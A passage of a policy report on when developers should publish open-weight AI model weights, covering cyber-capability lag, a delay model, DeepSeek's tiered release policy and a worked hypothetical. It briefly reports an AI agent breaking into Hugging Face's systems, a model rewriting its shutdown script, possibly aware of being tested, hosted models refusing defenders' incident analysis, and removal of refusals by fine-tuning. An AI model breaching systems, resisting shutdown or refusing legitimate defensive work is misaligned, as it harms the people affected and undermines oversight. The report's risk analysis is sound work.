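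How long a head start like Anthropic's lasts depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The estimate of four to seven months at the start of this report comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

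AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the real lag may be slightly shorter. Barry's later analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In December, AISI wrote that the gap had "broadly held".

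Because of this lag, when a closed model gains a dangerous capability, defenders can expect to have several months before anyone can download a model with the same capability. Open-weight developers don't have to arrange this warning. Z.ai's two-week delay added only about 7% to 12% to a lag of four to seven months. The warning is much more useful to organisations that can use the closed model in the meantime, and a small project outside Glasswing may get the warning without access to that model.

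### Rivals, small defenders and well-resourced attackers

A developer may object that delaying its model achieves nothing if a rival publishes an equivalent one. For GLM-5.3, this objection largely held for finding flaws but much less for exploiting them. The day before Z.ai's announcement, DeepSeek had published a model that scored 83.3% on CyberGym, about a point below GLM-5.3. But GLM-5.3 scored 22 points above Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, so people who wanted a downloadable model to build attacks had good reason to wait for it. That advantage probably ended in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks.

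The objection is therefore strongest when the delay is long or the developer is not in the lead. It is also weaker as a general rule than as a judgement about one release. If two developers each publish because the other is about to, both models may become public sooner than either developer thought wise.

Z.ai argued that closed models leave out smaller security teams and open-source maintainers. An attack in July 2026 shows how this can happen. An autonomous agent, driven mainly by an internal OpenAI research model that was being tested with reduced safeguards, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands, so they ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. Nobody has compared the models on the same evidence, so it is unclear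 how much worse off Hugging Face would have been without GLM-5.2. The case supports publishing capable models eventually more than publishing them immediately, because defenders could keep using GLM-5.2 during the two-week wait for its successor.

The remaining objection is that sophisticated attackers can get around a delay. They might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, train a copy on a hosted model's answers or use a comparable foreign model. Small defenders can do few of these things, so a long restriction could hold them back more than it holds back the most dangerous attackers.

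### A model of who is delayed

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this objection into a mathematical model. It covers sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers who would mostly use whatever is easy to get, and a large, scattered population of defenders. It compares four policies: keeping the AI model under controlled access, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it immediately with safeguards, and publishing it immediately with almost none.

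Under controlled access, each group obtains an adequate substitute at a constant rate *λ*, so its chance of having one by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*λt*) and its average wait is 1/*λ*. Commey's main example uses illustrative rather than measured rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

If the model is worth *q* to a group, immediate publication adds *q*e^(−*λt*) to the group's expected value at time *t*. After one year, with equal *q*, publication adds 0.39*q* for sophisticated attackers and 0.50*q* for defenders. Defenders gain more because fewer of them would have found a substitute by then. This comparison does not settle whether to publish, because opportunistic attackers, whose *λ* is close to zero, gain nearly the full *q*, and the model may be more useful for attack than for defence.

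In this example, substitutes hardly matter over a delay as short as Z.ai's. A sophisticated attacker has only a 3.6% chance of obtaining one within two weeks, so the delay would hold back nearly every attacker. The objection applies mainly to restrictions that last months or years, or to attackers who already have an equivalent model when the delay begins.

Commey also calculates how likely selected defenders are to benefit from early access. They have to put protection in place before a sophisticated attacker finds a substitute and before the weights become public. If they do so at rate *μ* and the developer publishes after time *τ*, the probability is

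*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)),

where *λ* is the attackers' rate. The table applies this formula to different delays, with *λ* at 0.95. Commey's main example sets *μ* at 2.5, so that deployment takes about five months on average. The last column shows what happens if it takes two years.

| Delay before publication | Success if deployment averages five months | Success if it averages two years |
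|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 2% |
| Three months | 42% | 10% |
| Six months | 60% | 18% |
| One year | 70% | 26% |
| No publication | 72% | 34% |

Longer delays help a great deal at first, then very little, because attackers become more likely to find a substitute for the model before defenders are ready. Deploying defences faster can achieve more than a longer delay. Defenders who need five months on average have a better chance of being ready before attackers with three months of early access than defenders who need two years would have if the developer never published the weights.

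Commey ranks the four policies by also counting the other benefits and harms of openness, including lasting harm from releasing weights that nobody can recall. In the main example, the best policy is to give selected defenders access for 1.72 years before publication, but immediate publication with safeguards ranks a close second. Commey warns against treating this delay as a recommendation because it is near the calculation's two-year limit.

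The ranking changes easily with the assumed values. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values and found that publishing immediately with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publishing with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges of values by judgement, so these percentages are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 32.3% of combinations with wider ranges and in 7.7% with narrower ones. The harm done by opportunistic attackers made a particularly large difference. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for that harm and in 38.2% in the highest quarter.

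The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. It treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, although GLM-5.3 was close to the best closed models at finding flaws and far behind at exploiting them. It doesn't include leaks from the selected defenders. It also has the developer commit to a policy at the start, so it puts no value on what the developer might learn while waiting. The chance to learn is a reason to wait if the developer expects its tests to be informative and would act on the results.

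Commey's most useful practical suggestion is to tie early access to what defenders have done, such as testing patches and protecting particular systems, rather than to a date. For example, Z.ai could have waited until the maintainers had fixed the most serious of its 1,097 high and critical flaws. But a few slow or abandoned projects could then delay publication for years, so the developer would also need to decide how many unfixed flaws to accept.

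## Deciding whether to publish the weights

A developer that has tested its model and given defenders time to prepare still has to decide whether it knows enough to publish the weights. It should write the rule for that decision before the results arrive, because a company that has spent a year building a model can usually find a reason to release it. Several such rules appeared in 2025 and 2026. All of them call for a separate decision about making weights public, but they differ on what to compare a model with, and none sets a numerical limit.

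### What a release condition has to specify

A release condition should state what evidence the developer needs, what result would be good enough, who judges the result, and what happens if the model fails or the result is unclear. A condition such as "We will publish when we are confident that the model is safe" specifies none of these, so no result could breach it.

A developer worried about attacks on company networks might require a test before publishing the weights. An outside team spends up to $1 million altering the final weights, and the altered model must then have less than a 10% chance of taking over a particular simulated network in one attempt. A committee with no stake in sales decides whether the model has passed. If it fails, the developer keeps the weights on its servers until it has changed the model and repeated the test.

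The condition for publishing has to cover unclear results, which are common. If the altered model fails in all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 10%, the developer would need 29 failures in a row (0.9^29 ≈ 0.05). Two developers with the same test and the same 10% threshold could therefore act differently after ten failures. One that publishes unless the test reveals a problem would publish, while one that publishes only if the test shows the rate to be below 10% would run at least 19 more attempts.

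Testing cannot determine the 10% figure, which depends on how much harm the developer and everyone else should tolerate. Writing the figure down early at least stops the developer from choosing a convenient one afterwards.

### DeepSeek's three levels

The policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026 comes closer to a set of release conditions than anything else here. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that, in each domain, the company asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given release channel can make the risk acceptable. The model's tendencies matter little for misuse of public weights, since a user can change those tendencies by fine-tuning the model.

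DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and with other companies' leading closed-weight models. Based on this comparison, it assigns the model one of three levels in each domain.

| Level | The model's position in the domain | What DeepSeek needs before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
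| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, safeguards, a test without guardrails and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

A red line marks an outcome the developer regards as unacceptable. At L2, DeepSeek has to apply its safeguards strictly, preferring those that still work after release, and consider publishing in stages. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable at any level, it will not go ahead. It can then pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

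TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company sets the level separately for each domain and ignores overall benchmark rankings. This is sensible, because a model that is mediocre in general could still be better at hacking than any other available model. But the same weights contain all of a model's abilities, so the strictest level in any domain has to apply to the whole release.

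Accounts of the policy differ on two details. 程 lists the test without guardrails as a condition for L2, while Liu and TechNode report that DeepSeek will run it on every model it plans to publish. The broader version makes more sense because the company could easily assign a model too low a level without that test. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and Liu also describe the levels as a comparison of capability, whereas 程 describes L1 as a comparison of risk. These comparisons could give different results for a model that is slightly weaker than its rivals but much easier to run.

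The safety margin is the least definite part. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the margin. If the red line corresponded to 90% on some hacking test and a model scored 70%, with a margin of error of 9 points, the gap would be 20 points from the estimate or 11 from the top of the range. If an attacker could plausibly add 10 points with better training, only 1 of those 11 points would be left. DeepSeek could document any of these three figures as its margin, but only the 1-point figure takes account of what people will do with the weights.

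The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts, but a release doesn't require their agreement. DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from those that manage releases, which should make it harder to put pressure on the evaluators. But the committee represents both interests, and Liu doubts that companies will keep voluntary safety promises that conflict with commercial interests.

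DeepSeek also promises to state in each model card that it has assessed the model, summarize the results, and explain why it is publishing. Outsiders will therefore get some explanation of every release, which is more than Z.ai gave for GLM-5.3. At L3, though, they may learn that a margin exists but not how large it is.

### Three zones and four factors

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 starts from how much risk society can absorb. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four factors together:

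- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and under what oversight
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm with it, from ordinary users to well-funded groups
- **Enabling capability:** the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it

A release crosses the threshold when the first three factors exceed what the fourth can absorb. The same weights could therefore be too dangerous to release this year and acceptable next year, after people have repaired their software. Unchanged weights could also become more dangerous if defences get worse. This approach describes risk better than a ranking of models does, but it is harder to apply. No common unit measures both hacking skill and the speed at which hospitals install updates, and Tse and colleagues recommend an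 overall judgement instead of a test for each factor.

The judgement puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights in full, provided the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and maliciously fine-tuned versions. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms apply safeguards, so the developer restricts access or widens it in stages. In the red zone, the model has crossed a red line, and the developer suspends the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, only the wider ecosystem can respond, for example by strengthening its defences.

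Tse and colleagues argue that capability thresholds should be lower for public weights than for hosted models, because filters and bans reduce some of the risk of a hosted model. A single threshold for both would be either too strict for the hosted model or too lenient for the public weights.

The framework does not cover loss of control, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk. Concordia AI's own assessment of DeepSeek's model provides some evidence that it does. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script more than three times as often without the provider's guardrails, although it may have recognised that it was being tested. DeepSeek's decision to include loss of control seems more cautious.

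Z.AI had a direct interest in the framework because it had published GLM-5.3 less than three months earlier. Tse and colleagues present that release as an example of good practice but do not assign the model to a zone. Assigning it to one would have shown other developers how much hacking ability the green zone allows.

### Rules without thresholds

Thinking Machines would "choose the most open option the evidence supports" at each step and use what it learns from each release to guide the next. The company says it has not settled what evidence should justify a step, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what should halt progress or how to measure whether society is ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework with stop conditions. Until it does, two people could apply the principle to the same test results and reach opposite decisions.

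In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiers of openness. Most models could remain fully open. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific benefits, the developer could let credentialed researchers download the weights, as some biomedical databases do with sensitive data. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they cannot obtain the weights. If no form of release is safe, the developer should not release the model.

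Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead in setting thresholds, because one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous. In their 2025 example, Anthropic flagged potentially high chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Claude Opus 4, while DeepSeek's R1, which had a higher overall benchmark score, was free to download. They concede that an overall score does not measure the same thing as Anthropic's tests, so the example is better evidence that procedures are inconsistent than that the two models were equally dangerous. Their second tier also relies on approved researchers not sharing the weights, but LLaMA's weights leaked within about a week of being released to researchers.

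| Rule | Main comparison | Threshold | Who decides | When the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Other open and closed models, then red lines | Relative levels and an undefined margin | Its own committee at L2 and L3 | No public weights at L3 without a documented margin |
| Tse and colleagues | What society can absorb | Red lines and overall judgement | The developer, with outside audits for the most capable models | The developer reports the uncertainty and takes it into account |
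| Thinking Machines | The model and the defences around it | Not yet written | The company | Not yet settled |
| Özcan and colleagues | Specific threats | For safety institutes and experts to develop | Developers, using shared standards | No release until the developer has shown that it is safe |

### Marginal risk

The usual argument for publishing a strong model is that people can already download one just as dangerous. This is a claim about the model's marginal risk, *H*₁ − *H*₀, where *H*₀ is the expected harm from existing models and tools, and *H*₁ is the expected harm once the new model is added to them. A very dangerous model can have a marginal risk close to zero if it is nearly the same as a public one, because withholding it would protect hardly anyone.

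In that simple case the argument is right. It gets weaker the more the new model differs from the old ones, and its conclusion depends heavily on the baseline, meaning whatever the developer counts as already existing. On ExploitBench, for example, GLM-5.3 scored 22 points above the best earlier open-weight model in Z.ai's comparison and nearly 24 points below the best closed one. The developer could accurately call such a model a large advance or no advance at all, depending on the baseline.

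The open baseline is usually the better one for deciding whether to publish weights. The closed model's score was measured without its cybersecurity safeguards, and most attackers can use such a model only with its filters on and at the risk of a ban. Tse and colleagues call the added risk minimal when a capability is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, and the capability behind a closed model's best score may be neither. The fair comparison is with what an attacker could get from the hosted service through jailbreaks, stolen keys and false accounts, which is more than nothing but probably much less than the closed model's score suggests.

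Testers should also prepare the new model and the baseline model in the same way before comparing them. If they fine-tune only the new model, as OpenAI largely did with gpt-oss, they will exaggerate what it adds. They will underestimate what it adds if it still refuses requests but outsiders have removed the baseline model's refusals.

Developers tend to forget that the benefits of publishing, like the risks, need to be measured against the models people already have. If a model adds no danger because it is nearly identical to an existing one, it probably adds little value either. The case for publishing is strongest when a model improves on what people can download in ways they want, such as medical knowledge or a neglected language, but is no better at hacking or biology.

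### Easier access and small steps

A model can pose more risk than an equally capable one if more people can run it, and capability tests would not detect the difference. Suppose that 1,000 groups can afford to run the strongest open-weight model, and that a developer produces an equally capable one that runs on a single workstation, so that 50,000 groups can use it. If one group in a thousand would misuse either model, the number of groups misusing it rises from 1 to 50.

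This is presumably why Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capability "important but not sufficient". Before publishing Inkling, the company also considered whether the model's ability to handle images and audio, its ease of customisation or its accessibility could make harmful capability meaningfully easier to use. Under DeepSeek's policy, a model slightly weaker than the best open one but a tenth of its size would be L1 if the levels compare capability, but evaluators could put it higher if they compare risk. The second reading is safer, but risk is much harder to estimate than capability.

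Small increases in risk can also add up. Even if every developer followed a rule never to publish a model that raises total risk by more than 5%, the total could double within a year. This would happen if five developers each published three models that year and each model raised the risk by the full 5% (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08). On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored just 7.8 points above GLM-5.2, but open models gained 30 points between June and the end of August 2026, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

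A purely relative rule cannot prevent this, because each release raises the baseline for the next one. A model that was L2 in August can be L1 in November only because a rival has published a stronger one, and L1 requires no red-line analysis. If the rival's model was too dangerous to publish, every other developer can now publish a comparable model under ordinary procedures.

DeepSeek and Tse et al. both recognise that small increases in risk can add up. DeepSeek's risk estimates list a model's cumulative and marginal contributions separately, along with the severity, likelihood and uncertainty of the harm. Tse et al. want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed where the threshold should be. Developers could also compare every candidate with a fixed baseline, such as the strongest open-weight model of a year earlier, and require a red-line analysis whenever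 the gap is large. This would prevent each developer from treating a large rise in risk as a series of small ones, although the total could still rise because no developer controls what the others publish.

### What openness is worth, and Anthropic's position

A rule that counted only risks would never allow publication. Tse and colleagues group the benefits of open weights into outside scrutiny, easier research, wider use, and a broader spread of power over AI. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that these benefits may outweigh the added risk.

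Some of these benefits do not require public weights. Vetted researchers can study a model on the developer's machines, and defenders can get early access. But a clinic that cannot send patient records to another company, or a school without a reliable internet connection, needs a copy it can run itself. So does anyone who does not want to depend on a provider that may raise its prices or withdraw the model. When a developer compares publication with a restricted release, it should count only the benefits that the restricted release would not provide. An older open-weight model may be good enough for a clinic, which reduces the benefit of publishing the newest one.

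The release of Kimi K3 turned the publication of model weights into a political dispute. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models, and calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout. On 27 July, Anthropic published a statement by Amodei, its chief executive, saying the company had never advocated a ban. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing about criminals.

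Amodei wants mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones. In the statement, he agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen some competition and give customers more control. He disputes its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

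Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that such companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. The letter's signatories have interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models. We can't infer from either interest whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models. The answer may well differ between hacking and biology, because a defender can install a software fix within minutes once it exists, but nobody can fix a biological vulnerability that quickly.

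Amodei is right that testing should inform the decision, but a test needs a threshold, and the statement does not include one. It also leaves open whether a model with public weights should have to meet a stricter standard than a hosted model with the same score. Tse and colleagues think it should, and developers' loss of filters and bans after publication is a strong reason to agree.

### One model under the rules

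A hypothetical model is better at hacking than any open-weight model but worse than the best closed ones. In the other domains, it is weaker than the open models. Its developer has hosted it for six months and confirmed no cases of serious misuse. The model refuses most requests for attacks, but a skilled person can remove the refusals in an afternoon.

The developer tests it on 100 hacking tasks. The strongest open-weight model solves 54 of them, or 58 after fine-tuning, and the best closed model solves 80 without its safeguards. The candidate's level under DeepSeek's policy depends on which version of it the testers use:

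| Version of the candidate | Tasks solved | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service with filters | 9 | L1 |
| No filters, refusals intact | 41 | L1 |
| Refusals removed | 62 | L2 |
| Refusals removed, then trained on hacking | 70 | L2 |

The policy assigns this model the right level only if the evaluators remove its refusals as well as the service-side guardrails. If they removed only the guardrails, the model would qualify for publication under ordinary procedures, even though anyone could then remove the refusals in an afternoon and have the most capable hacking model available for download. The last result is also uncertain, since 70 successes in 100 tasks are compatible with a true rate of roughly 60% to 79%. That range is only just below the closed frontier, and a better attacker might raise the model to L3.

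If the developer settles on L2, it must then carry out a red-line analysis, for which the score of 70 is not enough. If the red line is that people with no hacking skill could take over a defended network, the developer needs to test how far novices get with the altered model on a realistic network that someone is defending. The developer would withhold the weights if the novices clearly succeeded, and would leave the decision to the committee if they clearly failed.

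The committee would have to use its judgement on several points, and two careful committees could disagree on all of them. It must apply safeguards and prefer those that last, but this model has no lasting safeguard against hacking, and the policy does not require one for release. It must consider a staged release but may decide against one. It must also decide whether a 12-point advantage over the best open model, measured after both are fine-tuned, is large enough to matter.

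Under the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, the developer would find it hard to put the model in the green zone, because the risk would have to be broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. Unless the model crosses a red line, it belongs in the yellow zone, where the developer restricts or stages access. This conflicts with DeepSeek's rule, under which a model that satisfies the L2 conditions can go straight to public weights, because a model in the yellow zone stays restricted until something changes. Tse and colleagues allow a staged release in the yellow zone but do not say exactly what would permit its last step.

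Thinking Machines could not reuse its argument for Inkling, because this model does extend what people can do with open weights. The company would probably offer hosted fine-tuning or access for defenders. Özcan and colleagues might let credentialed researchers download the weights if the scientific benefit was clear, but a leak would have the same effect as publication, so a sandbox would be safer.

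The pieces of evidence differ greatly in how much they should affect the decision:

| Evidence | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|
| Hacking score after fine-tuning, compared with the best open model after the same treatment | Large: it separates L1 from L2 and measures the marginal risk |
| What novices can do with the altered model on a defended network | Large: it can show that the model crosses a red line |
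| Distance from the closed frontier | Moderate: it separates L2 from L3, but says little about harm |
| Progress in repairing the flaws that the model can find | Moderate to large: it determines how much society can absorb |
| Six quiet months of hosting | Very small, although one serious attack would have counted heavily against release |
| A high rate of refusal | Almost none, because people can remove the refusals |

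On these facts, the developer should not publish yet. The altered model would give attackers a good deal more than the models they can already download, no safeguard would survive publication, and the quiet months provide almost no evidence on either point. The strongest argument for publishing is that small defenders also need a better model than the one they can download now. The developer can meet part of that need with hosted access, and it can publish later if this decision proves too cautious.

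### Stopping short, and reopening the question

Restricted access can be the final stage of a release. The developer might keep the model hosted indefinitely, offer fine-tuning on its own servers, or publish a weaker version. A newer option is to train certain abilities into separate modules and leave the dangerous modules out of the published weights. In its statement, Anthropic calls its research on this with the company AE Studio promising, but Tse and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated this separation only at small scale.

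The disadvantages of ending a staged release before publishing the weights grow over time. Özcan and colleagues accept that future models may be too capable to release safely at any tier of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They suggest that developers committed to openness could do more to help people use existing open models. This would serve many users well, but not defenders whose attackers have newer models.

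A decision to withhold weights should come with a list of what could change it. Thinking Machines points out that a model held back today can become less risky as defences improve. For the hypothetical hacking model, the developer could commit to reconsidering once maintainers have fixed 90% of the serious flaws the model found in widely used software and enough users have installed the fixes. It could also reconsider if it develops a safeguard that outside teams fail to remove with a realistic budget, or if novices get no further with the altered model than with the best public model.

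Other changes could move the model to a lower level without making it any safer. If a closed developer releases a much stronger model, an L3 model can become L2 even though it remains just as useful to an attacker who downloads it. If a rival publishes a stronger open-weight model, however, the marginal risk does fall, and withholding the weights may achieve little. The developer should still check that the rival's model is as cheap to run and as easy to alter as its own. It should also compare its model with both the fixed baseline and the new one.

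In biology, fewer developments would reopen the question of whether to publish the weights. Maintainers can repair software in weeks or months, but vaccines, stockpiles and better screening of DNA orders take years, so improved defences are unlikely to reopen it soon. New evidence about the model is more likely to do so, such as tests showing that a new version trained on filtered data still lacks dangerous biological knowledge after a well-funded team has tried to train it in.

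New evidence can also strengthen the case for withholding the weights. A cheaper way to fine-tune large models, or a tool that links them into automated attacks, may make last year's reassuring test results obsolete. The developer can still change its decision while the weights are private, so it should set a date to repeat the test and decide again, without committing to publish then.
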